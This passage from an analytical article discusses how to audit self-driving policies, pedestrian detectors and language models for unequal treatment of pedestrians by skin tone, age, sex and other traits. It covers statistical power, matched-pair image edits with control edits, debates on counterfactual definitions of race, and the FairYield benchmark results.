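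The runs should be in random order so that fading light affects every group equally. Whoever decides from the recording when braking began shouldn't know which pedestrian was at the kerb. The car under test should also be the first to arrive, with no human driver ahead of it. Otherwise a policy that tends to follow the car in front would reproduce that driver's choice.

Automated vehicles are easier to test than human drivers in one respect. The Portland results average the behavior of well over a hundred drivers, some of whom may have been strongly biased and others not at all. A hundred runs with one software version all test the same policy, so a difference found in those runs applies to every car that uses that version.

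Choosing an outcome to measure becomes harder, because a well-built automated car probably stops at a marked crossing almost every time. A yes-or-no measure would then show nothing, as at Kahn's unmarked crossing, where almost nobody stopped. The stop-line result suggests using graded measures instead, such as when braking begins, how slow the car gets and how much room it leaves. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) similarly sorts each simulated case without a collision into one of five categories, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, passed 6 of the 14 competencies tested. An auditor could rerun the pedestrian cases with different people in them and compare the grades. Yoldas and colleagues asked language models about yielding in written scenes, which is much faster but involves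 no vehicle.

### What pedestrian detectors miss

Most published evidence about unequal treatment by driving software concerns only one component, the detector, which draws a box around each person it finds in a camera image. Researchers count a pedestrian as missed if none of these boxes overlaps enough with the one a human annotator drew around that pedestrian.

Wilson and colleagues (2019) tested detectors on one collection of street scenes and found that they were better at detecting pedestrians with lighter skin. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from four collections and labelled the pedestrians' sex and age by hand. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. The widely quoted gap of 20.14% is in percentage points; in relative terms, the detectors missed children 85% more often than adults.

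The first version of the paper reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones, by an average of 7.52 percentage points. The final version puts the gap at 0.44. Two of the eight detectors accounted for nearly all of the original gap. YOLOX missed 38.78% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 8.08% of light-skinned ones, and RetinaNet missed 38.78% and 10.76%. The average gap across the other six was about a quarter of a point, and three of them were slightly better at detecting dark-skinned pedestrians.

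A 30-point gap in one detector adds almost four points to an average across eight detectors. The two large gaps must therefore have mostly disappeared from the final version, unless opposite gaps in other detectors offset them. The averages for sex and age hardly changed, which suggests that the revision corrected those two detectors' skin-tone results rather than using a new set of images. The final introduction still lists skin tone among the significant biases, two sentences before it gives the gap as 0.44 points.

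A gap of 0.44 points doesn't establish equal treatment either. Only one of the four collections had skin-tone labels, covering 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people. With samples of that size, the gap for a detector that misses a third of pedestrians is uncertain by about 3.7 points in either direction.

These detectors are also old by now, and carmakers don't publish their own. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) included the newer YOLOv12 in a test on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, but it examined posture and partly hidden bodies. There seems to be no comparable study of current detectors by skin tone, age or sex. The detectors in the 2025 test more often missed people whose legs were together, whose arms were straight or who stood side-on to the camera. People with their legs together are usually standing still, as they do at a kerb.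 If one group waits at kerbs more than another, this effect alone would give the two groups different miss rates.

### From a missed box to a late brake

If a car's detector misses children more often than adults, children are probably at greater risk from that car, which is reason enough to fix it. But this doesn't show that age is a decision criterion, because the pedestrians also differed in other ways. Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to size. Children fill fewer pixels, and the pedestrians the detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes. On that explanation, the relevant feature is height, and a short adult faces the same risk as a child of equal height.

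Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, argue that real photographs cannot separate such factors. They used a driving simulator to place different people in the same fog and darkness. When clothing was similar, skin tone and sex made little difference to detection, while small body size always made it worse. They tested only one detector, and their computer-drawn skin may not reflect light as real skin does. Researchers can also edit a single feature of a real photograph.

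A miss in one image may also have no effect on the car, because its cameras capture the same pedestrian in many frames. If misses were independent, a detector with the average rates above would miss a child four frames in a row 3.7% of the time and an adult 0.3% of the time. Tesla's cameras capture four frames in about a tenth of a second. Both figures are far below the single-image miss rates, but the rate for children is now about twelve times the rate for adults, up from less than twice.

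In practice, misses are not independent, because whatever caused the detector to miss a person in one frame is usually still there in the next. Radar or lidar may detect the person anyway. An auditor therefore can't determine from detector scores alone whether the difference affects braking, and needs to test the complete vehicle to find out.

### Why outcome records mislead

Crash records describe complete vehicles and real harm. Goddard and colleagues cite US pedestrian death rates for 2000 to 2010 of 3.93 per 100,000 Black men and 1.78 per 100,000 White men. But a rate per resident depends on how much people walk and along which roads, as well as on how drivers behave. To judge a robotaxi fleet, an auditor would also need the number of encounters with each group and the conditions of each encounter.

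Suppose a car brakes late in 2% of daytime encounters and 10% of night-time ones, whoever the pedestrian is. One group has 20% of its encounters at night and another has 50%. The car brakes late in 3.6% of encounters with the first group and 6% with the second, even though it ignores group membership. Other factors could produce the same pattern, such as clothing if one group wears dark colours more often, height if one group includes more children, or location if one group lives beside faster roads.

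The usual remedy is to compare encounters under similar conditions, such as night with night and fast road with fast road. For example, in *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, Haddad, Podnar and colleagues recorded 1,296 hours of video at two intersections in Austin, Texas, and their final analysis covered 2,767 encounters between a pedestrian and a human driver. Drivers failed to yield to 12.5% of White pedestrians and 16.9% of Black pedestrians, a 35% higher rate. But Black pedestrians also crossed against the signal or outside the crosswalk more often, and drivers failed to yield to 34.8% of people who did that, compared with 12.4% of everyone else. Drivers also yielded less often to people who looked over 40.

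After statistical adjustment for these and other factors, including sex, time of day and visible signs of homelessness, drivers were still 22% more likely to fail to yield to Black or Brown pedestrians than to White ones. This figure isn't clearly a better estimate than 35%. Some people may cross outside the crosswalk because drivers don't stop for them at it, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured. If they cross there for unrelated reasons, the adjustment is right. The video doesn't show why people cross where they do, and no adjustment can account for things the researchers didn't record, such as how dark a person's coat was.

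Classifying people from video also introduces error. Haddad and colleagues reduced a ten-step skin-tone scale to three groups because the camera was far away, and they excluded 3,744 of the 20,995 crossings from their final analysis because the entries were incomplete or unclear. People are presumably harder to classify in the dark. If so, the missing cases come disproportionately from the conditions in which a car is most likely to fail.

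### How many runs a comparison takes

Staged trials avoid most of this confounding, because the auditor decides who stands where and when. Their limit is the number of runs. To detect a difference between two yield rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, she needs roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs with each group. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For yield rates of 95% and 93% the formula gives about 2,200 runs per group, or 4,400 in total. At one crossing every two minutes, roughly the Portland pace, that is almost 150 hours of testing. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

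The first Portland experiment had about 44 crossings per group, so it could reliably detect only a gap of roughly 30 points in how often the first car stopped. It found a gap of just under 7 points, which is compatible with anything from a 14-point advantage for Black pedestrians to a 28-point disadvantage.

Collisions are so rare that an auditor learns slowly from them, even with data from a large fleet. If a car hits 5 people per million encounters with one group and 10 per million with another, the auditor needs about 4.7 million encounters with each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

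Very large samples have the opposite problem. Khoshkdahan and colleagues note that with more than 100,000 pedestrians, even trivial differences become statistically significant. If their sample split evenly into two groups and a detector missed about 30% of each, a gap of 0.4 points would pass the usual test. They therefore also report Cohen's $h$, which measures the size of a difference and doesn't grow with the sample. An auditor should likewise report the size of a difference as well as whether it is statistically significant.

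### Showing that there is no difference

A manufacturer would usually want to show that its car treats two groups alike. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, since a small trial can easily miss a real one. In an equivalence test, the auditor first sets a margin, say one percentage point, and the car passes only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie between −1 and +1 percentage points.

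If the car really yields to both groups 95% of the time, an 80% chance of passing this test requires

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times 2\times 0.95\times 0.05}{0.01^2}\approx 8{,}100$$

runs per group. If the true rates are 95% and 94.5%, the car still deserves to pass, but the number rises to about 24,600. Statistics can't supply the margin. At a crossing that a thousand people from each group use every day, one point means ten more people from one group whom cars drive past. For collisions, a margin of one point would be absurdly wide.

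Sometimes a car never fails during the trial at all. Zero failures in $n$ runs don't mean a failure rate of zero. The highest rate $p$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A car that completes 300 clean runs with each of two groups might therefore still fail almost 1% of the time with one group and never with the other.

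The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the conditions of interest. In a simulator, a policy without randomness does the same thing in every run of the same scene, so 300 repetitions provide no more evidence than one.

### What pairing saves

Much of the variation between runs comes from the light and the car's approach speed rather than the pedestrian. In a matched pair, the auditor runs the same situation twice, changing only the pedestrian, and compares the two results.

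Suppose the yield rates are again 95% and 93%, and the car yields to both pedestrians in 92.5% of pairs, to neither in 4.5%, only to the first in 2.5%, and only to the second in 0.5%. Only the last two kinds of pair are evidence of a difference, and because they are rare, a lopsided split between them can be detected with fewer runs. The auditor needs about 590 pairs, or 1,180 runs instead of 4,400. The size of this reduction depends on how well the pairs match. If the two runs in a pair have no more in common than any other two, pairing reduces the number of runs by almost nothing.

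Pairing works well with a graded outcome, such as the moment of braking. Suppose the car brakes a tenth of a second later for darker-skinned pedestrians, and the moment of braking varies between encounters with a standard deviation of half a second. Detecting the delay would take about 390 unpaired runs per group. If careful matching cuts the standard deviation of the difference within pairs to 0.15 seconds, about 20 pairs are enough. Those pairs could be run in a day on a test track, but they would cover only one kind of encounter and should involve more than two faces.

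### Many groups at once

Three ranges of skin tone, two sexes, three age bands, and the presence or absence of a wheelchair make 36 kinds of pedestrian and 630 possible comparisons between them. If the auditor makes every comparison, with a 5% risk of false alarm in each, she should expect around 32 false alarms from a policy that ignores all four attributes.

The simplest correction divides the 5% among the 630 comparisons. The risk of even one false alarm then stays below 5%, but detecting a two-point difference now takes about 6,500 runs with each kind of pedestrian, or more than 230,000 in total.

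The auditor needs far fewer runs if she compares one attribute at a time and counts every run towards all of them. If she spreads 6,600 runs evenly over the 36 kinds, each skin-tone range and each age band gets 2,200 runs, and each sex gets 3,300. But these averages can miss a policy that treats only dark-skinned women in wheelchairs differently, because those women make up a small part of every average. Even a simpler combination takes many more runs to test. To find out whether the gap between light and dark skin is two points wider for women than for men, she needs nearly 18,000 runs, about four times as many as for a two-point gap between the sexes.

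She can also split the work in two. A first batch of runs over all 36 kinds shows which kind looks worst, and a second batch tests that kind alone, so she no longer has to correct for 630 comparisons. The second batch has to be new, because the worst of 36 results will look bad partly by luck. But the first batch can easily pick the wrong kind. Suppose a car yields to one kind of pedestrian 93% of the time and to all the others 95%. In 50 runs per kind, it would fail to yield to that kind 3.5 times on average and to each of the others 2.5 times, so some other kind would usually look worst by chance.

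## What can be learned by changing one feature of the scene?

An auditor who can feed her own images to the policy can match pairs of scenes far more closely than she could on a test track. She changes one feature in a recorded frame and runs the policy on both versions. The two inputs are otherwise identical, so any difference between the planned trajectories comes from the edit. It is harder to establish whether the difference comes from the feature she meant to change, and most of the work in a matched-pair test goes into this.

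### From a frame to a number

The auditor first picks frames in which the feature could matter. If a pedestrian is walking away from the road, a good policy does not react to them, whatever they look like. Pedestrians should also be close enough for the feature to be visible. In a camera image 1,600 pixels wide with a 70-degree view, a face 15 centimetres wide spans about 17 pixels at 10 metres and about 9 at 20 metres. Policies often shrink the image before using it, so a more distant face may provide little skin tone information.

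To remove a pedestrian, Yang and colleagues projected the person's annotated position into the camera image, traced the outline with a segmentation model, and used a second model to fill the gap with plausible background. One of their policies also uses lidar, so they deleted the laser points that fell on the pedestrian. The VLAs they tested use several camera views, but the team edited only the front one, so they kept only frames in which the pedestrian appeared in no other view.

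She then checks that the edit did what she intended. Yang and colleagues ran a separate pedestrian detector, which found the person in all of the original images and in 8.5% of the images after removal. If a policy reacts to whatever still looks like a person in those images, the test will underestimate how much the pedestrian affects its decisions.

A detector can't confirm a change of skin tone, since it should find a person both before and after the edit, but people can. In *SparseWAM*, a separate project that edited 1,600 driving images, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two annotators check that each edit was complete, that the road and the other traffic hadn't changed, and that the result looked real. The annotators rejected 1.82% of the first attempts.

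Finally the auditor runs the policy on both versions, with the same random seed if it uses one, and computes the average gap $\bar D$ between the two plans. For comparison, she also needs the gap that a control edit produces. Yang and colleagues call their version of the procedure the Check-Up, and it uses two displacements:

$$F=\bar D\big(X_{\text{original}},\,X_{\text{removed}}\big),\qquad I=\bar D\big(X_{\text{original}},\,X_{\text{night}}\big).$$

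Here $X_{\text{original}}$ is the plan for the unedited image, $X_{\text{removed}}$ is the plan with the pedestrian removed, and $X_{\text{night}}$ is the plan after a control edit that makes the scene look like night. $F$ is the movement that the pedestrian causes. $I$ is the movement that the lighting change causes, which the researchers think should be close to zero.

### Six policies and a missing pedestrian

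The Check-Up covered six policies with public weights. LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 are planners without a language model. Of these, only DiffusionDriveV2 also uses lidar. SimLingo, AutoVLA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 are VLAs. The main test used 246 recorded scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian close to the car's path.

The pedestrian's presence moved the plan further than the change in lighting did in only 4 to 23% of scenes. $F$ measures how far a plan moves but not where it goes, so Yang and colleagues also computed how much clearance the plan gained when the pedestrian was present. They counted a response as genuine avoidance only if the plan moved by at least half a metre, gained at least half a metre of clearance, and moved further than it did under the new lighting. Of the 1,476 combinations of scene and policy, 35 met all three conditions.

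That low number is weak evidence against the policies, because the car was standing still in most of the recordings and the right plan was often to stay put. The team therefore ran every scene again while telling the policies that the car was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second. Including the runs at the original speed, this gave 4,428 combinations. The team then kept only the 787 that called for a reaction, meaning those in which the policy, with the pedestrian removed, planned to pass within a metre of where that person would be. The policies showed genuine avoidance in 15 of them, or 1.9%. If anything, this count is too high, because there were no relit plans at the artificial speeds and the team had to drop the third condition there. The median gain in clearance was at most 3 centimetres for any policy.

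The 98% figure comes from 2.5-second plans that were never driven, so it is not the rate at which these policies would run people over. The artificial speeds also create odd inputs. AutoVLA takes four successive frames from each camera, and in many scenes those frames would show a car at rest while the speed input gives 8 metres per second. SimLingo learned to drive in a simulator and had never been trained on streets like these.

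However, the measure can detect a reaction when there is one. On a second set of frames, the researchers scored how much safety a policy gains from seeing the pedestrian, on a scale from −1 to 1. The six policies scored between 0.00 and 0.10. When the researchers substituted the path the human driver took, the score was 0.57. The gap is large, though some of it has other causes, because a human's path differs from a policy's plan for many reasons besides the pedestrian.

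The study also shows how outward behaviour can mislead. DiffusionDrive rarely came close to a pedestrian because it planned to drive only half as far as the human driver did, whether or not anyone was there. An observer at the kerb would mistake this for caution. SimLingo planned to drive more than twice as far as the human driver and had the most collisions with pedestrians. At 8 metres per second, its plans collided with the pedestrian's recorded path in 40.5% of cases with the person visible and 36.6% with the person removed.

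### How good a control is darkness?

The lighting edit is a demanding comparison because it changes every pixel in the image, while a pedestrian covers a small part of it. Under the night-style edit, planned speed rose by 37% for DiffusionDrive, 16% for SimLingo and 12% for LTF, and all three passed closer to the pedestrian. A sensible driver might well slow down at night, but only DiffusionDriveV2 did so noticeably, by 8%.

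*SparseWAM* compares how far an image's internal representation shifts when the lead car disappears or a pedestrian appears with how far it shifts under night or rain. The ratio of the first shift to the second was between 0.19 and 0.43 for three widely used image encoders, which turn pixels into the features a planner works with. It was 1.41 for the paper's own encoder, which was trained on planning. These figures describe representations, not plans, so they don't show that a car with the better encoder would brake for more people. They do suggest that a policy's oversensitivity to light depends partly on its design and isn't a fixed property of driving networks.

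In a test of skin tone, the control edit needs to be about as large as the test edit and in about the same place. Darkening the whole image is a poor control because, at 10 metres, the face and hands of a pedestrian in long sleeves fill a few hundred pixels. Changing those pixels will almost always change the plan less than changing the whole image does, even if the policy brakes later for dark-skinned people.

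The Check-Up included one control of this kind. Yang and colleagues pasted filled-in patches onto empty road, where they covered nobody, and measured how far the plan moved. It moved 5 to 17% as far as it did when they removed a pedestrian, so traces of the editing explain little of that effect, but they could explain all of a smaller one. If removing a pedestrian moves a plan by 2 metres, traces of the editing would move it by 10 to 34 centimetres. Braking 0.05 seconds later at 50 km/h moves the plan by about 30 centimetres, which is within that range. Recolouring skin probably leaves fainter traces than filling in a whole person, but the auditor has to measure them.

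### When finding nothing means nothing

Suppose an auditor had darkened the pedestrian's skin in those 787 cases and found that the plans stayed the same. This wouldn't show that the six policies ignore skin tone, because the typical plan also stayed almost the same when the pedestrian was removed. A policy that doesn't plan to brake for anyone can't plan to brake later for some people than for others, so the result wouldn't show how it treats people in the cases where it does react.

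The problem is probably not limited to these six policies. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) describes the opposite kind of edit, inserting hazards into real driving images across 21 tasks. The planners it tested frequently failed to keep a safe distance from these hazards.

The auditor could restrict her test to frames in which the policy reacts to the pedestrian. At the Check-Up's rate of 1.9%, she would have to search about 21,000 cases that call for a reaction to find 400 in which the policy reacts. This selection can also bias the result. Suppose most of the original pedestrians have light skin and she keeps the frames in which the policy braked for the original. In some of those frames it will have braked partly by chance, and it won't always brake again for the edited version. The policy will then seem to brake less for dark skin even if it ignores skin tone. She can avoid this bias by keeping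 every frame in which the policy reacts to either version.

### A protocol for skin tone

A usable test needs four edits of every frame. The first removes the pedestrian, which should have a large effect and so serves as a positive control. The second darkens the pedestrian's skin tone. The third changes the colour of the jacket, which shows how strongly the policy reacts to a harmless change in the same person's appearance. The fourth is an artefact control, in which the auditor uses the same software to apply the same darkening to a patch of wall about as large as the visible skin.

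The artefact control can overturn a result, as Xu (2026) found in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, a study of programs that rate image quality, not of driving. Xu took 210 photographs of real faces and made the skin lighter or darker in small steps. Two of the four programs gave lower scores whether the skin was made lighter or darker. When Xu applied the same shift to the parts of the picture that weren't skin, the scores of those two programs fell by a statistically indistinguishable amount, so most of the apparent response to skin tone was a response to editing.

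Xu also ran the test on computer-generated faces, where one program showed a strong preference for darker skin. On the real photographs, it preferred lighter skin, and the preference was less than a sixth as large. An auditor who relies on simulated pedestrians could therefore get even the direction of a bias wrong. She should edit real footage where she can, and she should test both darkening the skin of light-skinned people and lightening the skin of dark-skinned people.

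The jacket edit carries a different risk. Many current image editors redraw the whole picture from a written instruction and make unrequested changes. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) reports that such editors lightened the subject's skin in 62 to 71% of their outputs. The rate was 72 to 75% for portraits of Black and Indian people and 44% for portraits of White people. An auditor who asked one of these programs for a green jacket might also get a lighter face. Her control would then contain part of the effect she is testing for, which would make the real effect look smaller. To guard against this, she can copy only the jacket's pixels from the edited image into the original and measure the skin's lightness in both versions.

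Other attributes are harder to edit cleanly. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) gave human annotators a list of nine features, including facial hair, jawline and hairline, to check face pairs that were meant to differ only in sex. Editing age would also mean changing height, posture and gait, and a single image doesn't show gait.

### Reading the results

The numbers below are invented. They describe four policies that an auditor tested at 50 km/h on the same 400 frames, all of which call for a reaction. The first four rows give the average displacement of the plan in metres.

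| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the pedestrian | 2.10 | 0.06 | 2.05 | 2.20 |
| Darkening the skin | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Changing the jacket colour | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Darkening a patch of wall | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Average delay in braking with darker skin | 0.05 s | no braking | 0.00 s | 0.05 s |

Policy A uses skin tone. It reacts strongly to pedestrians, and darkening their skin moves its plan four times as far as changing their jacket, although the jacket covers more pixels. The last row gives the direction of this effect. If the delay varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds, the 95% margin of error over 400 pairs is about 0.015 seconds, so chance is a poor explanation for a delay of 0.05 seconds.

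An auditor who ran only the skin-tone edit would reach the same verdict on policies B and C. B's small numbers are uninformative because it barely reacts to the pedestrian at all. C reacts as strongly as A, so its small numbers are informative, and the data rule out an average delay of more than about 0.015 seconds, in which the car travels 20 centimetres. The effect could still be larger in a few kinds of scene, so the auditor should look at the frames with the largest shifts and test similar ones.

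Policy D shows the same delay as A, but it reacts just as much to a darker patch of wall, so the auditor can't attribute the delay to skin tone. She can't clear the policy either, because the editing artefact could be masking a real effect. She needs a less disruptive way to edit the scene before she can decide.

If the jacket row had shown policy A also braking 0.05 seconds later whenever the jacket became darker, the policy would probably be relying on contrast between the person and the background. Skin tone would still be a decision criterion, but the remedy would be to improve how well the policy detects people, not to correct the human habits it copied.

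### From one plan to a whole drive

All these tests are open-loop, meaning that the policy produces a plan for a recorded frame and the test ends there. In a closed-loop test, the policy acts on its plan, the scene responds, and the policy plans again from the car's new position.

Guan and colleagues give several reasons why the two kinds of test disagree. One is that open-loop scores usually compare a plan with what the human driver did, so they penalise plans that are different but just as good. This hardly affects a matched-pair test, which compares the policy with itself. The other reasons still apply. Recorded frames contain only situations that human drivers got into, and the other road users in them can't react to what the car does.

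This can distort the result in either direction. A policy that makes a new plan ten times a second might ignore a pedestrian 12 metres away but brake for the same person at 8, in which case the Check-Up underrates it. A displacement of a few centimetres in a single plan could also grow into a different outcome. At a crossing, a car that slows slightly early encourages the person at the kerb to step out, and then it has to stop. If the car slows a moment later, the person may already have decided to wait.

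Closed-loop results look better than 1.9%. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests on 28 kinds of safety-critical event in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 81% for a planner that follows written rules. The policies and events differ from those in the Check-Up, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the open-loop set-up accounts for part of the missing avoidance.

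There is no fixed rate for converting open-loop results into closed-loop results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work by Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures among models of the same design, but the relationship did not hold across different designs. An auditor who knows how much a 30-centimetre displacement matters in one car therefore can't assume that it matters as much in another.

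Auditors can run matched pairs in closed loop, but *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that, for safety reasons, they have to do so almost entirely in simulation. Simulators that use game graphics have the same problem Xu found with synthetic faces. Newer ones rebuild real streets from driving logs and render what the car would see from its new position. The pedestrian's skin then has to look right from every angle, so the auditor must edit a three-dimensional model instead of a picture.

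The two runs also diverge, because once the car brakes slightly later in one of them, its cameras show a slightly different street. These later differences are a legitimate part of the result, since the edit caused them. But any small disturbance can grow in the same way, so the jacket and the wall patch also have to be tested in closed loop. It is probably most efficient to screen thousands of frames in open loop and then simulate the scenes in which changing skin tone changed the plan, along with a random sample of the rest in case the screening missed something.

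### Can anyone change race and nothing else?

The discussion so far has been about skin tone, but accusations of discrimination are usually about race. Some scholars deny that changing one trait while holding the others fixed can test for racial discrimination.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, attacks the idea that discrimination is the effect of switching a person's race while everything else about them stays the same. Researchers get around the practical difficulty of switching race by sending employers identical applications under different names, and Eddie Murphy got around it in a 1984 television sketch by putting on white make-up and walking around New York. She objects instead that the idea works only if race is nothing more than its outward signs, such as skin colour. In her view, race is a social status that centuries of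 slavery, segregation and exclusion attached to those signs, and it shapes how people interpret everything else about a person.

She illustrates this with an imaginary society in which commoners step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes. An anthropologist who concluded that the commoners were reacting to the capes would have missed that they were making way for Royals.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the argument to the causal diagrams that fairness researchers draw. In the usual diagram of the Berkeley case, sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department. Separating the two paths requires modularity, which means that one can change either mechanism without disturbing the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this fails for sex, because many of its supposed effects are part of what it means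 to be a man or a woman in our society. Taking them all away would leave a bodily trait without the social meaning that makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

The best-known way around such difficulties predates both papers. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying perceived traits instead of actual ones. For example, an experimenter only has to change what an employer believes about an applicant's race. The experiment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait, and everything before that moment is taken as given. In a 2007 blog post, *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner wrote that this works only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for whatever happened earlier.

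For a driving policy, that moment is the first frame that shows the pedestrian. The reasons this person has to cross an unlit road come earlier. It is fair to excuse the policy for them, but not a city that decides where to put crossings.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that perceptions of race are also hard to isolate. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to see a shove as violent if a Black person did it, and more likely to classify someone as Black if the person wore low-status clothes. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads two files, one on a Black suspect and one on a White suspect, neither of whom has a previous arrest. Because the police arrest Black people much more often, the Black suspect's clean record is more surprising. Making two people the same in one respect therefore makes them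 different in another, so researchers who choose which respects to equalise are making a moral choice about who deserves equal treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want them to state that choice openly, but don't reject the conclusions of most existing experiments.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, takes a position in between. The experiments with job applications change a signal of race, which matters because employers treat it as a signal of race. Similarly, putting a cape on a commoner is a good way to test whether people make way for Royals, though it won't explain why the society has them. Weinberger accepts that what counts as a signal of race is partly a social and moral question.

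This account seems to me to fit a driving policy best, if the auditor is careful about what she concludes. She changes a specific set of pixels, and she doesn't need a theory of race to establish that the car then brakes later. The objection is stronger when she finds no effect. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) treats race as a collection of elements, including skin tone, hair, facial features and clothing, and any one study can vary only a few of them. A policy that copied human drivers could respond to a combination of these elements but not to any one of them alone.

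The auditor can test for this by varying two features together. Let $T$ be the moment when braking starts. The quantity

$$\big[T(\text{dark, hoodie})-T(\text{light, hoodie})\big]-\big[T(\text{dark, blazer})-T(\text{light, blazer})\big]$$

is above zero if darker skin delays braking more for people in hoodies than for people in blazers. Suppose, to invent another example, that the delay is 0.08 seconds with hoodies and zero with blazers. An auditor who edited only people in blazers would clear a policy that discriminates. For the same reason, the jacket in the control edit should go from blue to green and not from a blazer to a hoodie, which carries a social meaning of its own.

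Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would probably still object that the formula treats skin and clothing as separate features, when people see a single person. They would also point out that it can't determine which comparison is fair. That question is much easier to answer for braking than for prosecution. People disagree about how a prosecutor should weigh an arrest record in a society that polices some groups more heavily, but it is hard to think of a view of justice on which a hoodie, a skin tone or both would justify braking later.

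## Do language models that drive or direct robots treat people differently?

If a language model decides from a written description of the scene, an auditor can test whether it treats people differently by changing a single word, whereas changing a pedestrian's skin tone in a photograph takes careful editing and several control edits. Researchers have run hundreds of thousands of these text comparisons, mostly on general-purpose models not trained to drive or control a robot.

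In some research designs for vehicles, a vision-language model describes the camera image and a language model decides from the description whether to stop. In others, the vision-language model makes that decision directly from the image. Developers of vision-language-action models (VLAs) such as Alpamayo train a similar model further on driving.

### One street and many pedestrians

Yoldas and colleagues built a benchmark called FairYield to test whether such models repeat the bias of human drivers at crossings. They took 23,812 images from three public collections of driving images, keeping only those in which annotators had marked exactly one pedestrian.

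Their "All Else Being Equal" test uses text. The team picked 3,346 images of people close to the car who began to cross in the following frame, and a vision-language model, Qwen-3-VL, described each image in at most five sentences. The researchers then deleted words that revealed the pedestrian's gender and discarded descriptions that implied the car had to stop. They added personal descriptions, such as "female", "Muslim", "wheelchair user" or "not well off financially", to each of the remaining 3,157 scenes. With combinations such as gender and age, this produced about 584,000 texts. Four language models decided whether the car should stop, and the team counted the answer, "yes" or "no", to which the model assigned the higher probability.

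The "Self-Consistency" test uses the images themselves. Photographs that differ only in the pedestrian hardly exist, so the researchers had each vision-language model sort the images by asking it whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car had to stop for the person to cross safely. For images where the model answered yes to both, they asked whether the car should stop and, separately, what the pedestrian's gender, skin tone, religion and other traits most likely were. They then compared how often the model chose to stop for each group it had guessed. The team had to leave out GPT-4o because it refused to guess, so a safeguard against profiling people also prevented an audit for discrimination.

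The median in this table is the middle value of the stop rates for all the groups tested.

| Model | Input | Median stop rate | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | Text | About 70% | Paralysed 10%; female 61%, no gender given 92% |
| Llama-3.1 | Text | Almost 100% | Paralysed 95%, every other disability label at least 99.6% |
| Mistral | Text | Almost 100% | Female 98%, male 97% |
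| GPT-4o | Text | Almost 100% | About half a point between some religions |
| Qwen-3-VL | Images | 30% | Female 35%, male 28% |
| SPHINX | Images | 15% | Black 20%, White 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | Images | 8% | Fair white skin 7%, very dark skin 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Images | 1% | Indian 50%, most other ethnicities below 4% |

These models have 7 to 13 billion parameters, except for GPT-4o, which is much larger. The researchers chose small models partly because a car would have trouble running larger ones on board.

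### Small shifts and large gaps

The text results look like one badly biased model and three nearly fair ones. But a stop rate is a poor measure of how strongly a description affects a model. Let $L_i$ be the log-odds of "yes" in scene $i$ without a personal description, and $\delta_i(g)$ the change when the text describes the pedestrian as belonging to group $g$. The stop rate is the share of the $N$ scenes in which "yes" still comes out ahead:

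$$\text{stop rate}(g)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i:\ L_i+\delta_i(g)>0\,\}.$$

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 52% in every scene, and the word "female" lowers it to 48%. The stop rate falls from 100% to zero. If the word lowers the probability from 99% to 60% instead, the stop rate stays at 100%, even though the probability fell much further. Qwen-3's gaps could therefore come from small shifts in scenes where "yes" and "no" were about equally likely, and GPT-4o could have larger shifts that don't show up in its near-perfect record.

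The stop rate still matters most to the pedestrian if the car acts on whichever answer is more probable. But a result that depends on many near-ties may change when someone rewords the question, so an auditor who repeats the test should also report the average shift in log-odds.

Qwen-3's gap between 61% and 92% amounts to about 980 scenes, far more than chance could explain, but GPT-4o's half-point gap amounts to only about 16. For each model, the seven single traits allow 214 comparisons between labels, and the team mentions no correction for making so many. On the other hand, its chi-square tests don't account for every label appearing in the same scenes, which usually makes such tests understate significance. Reading the 16 or so scenes is probably the best way to check GPT-4o's gap.

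### Which word made the difference?

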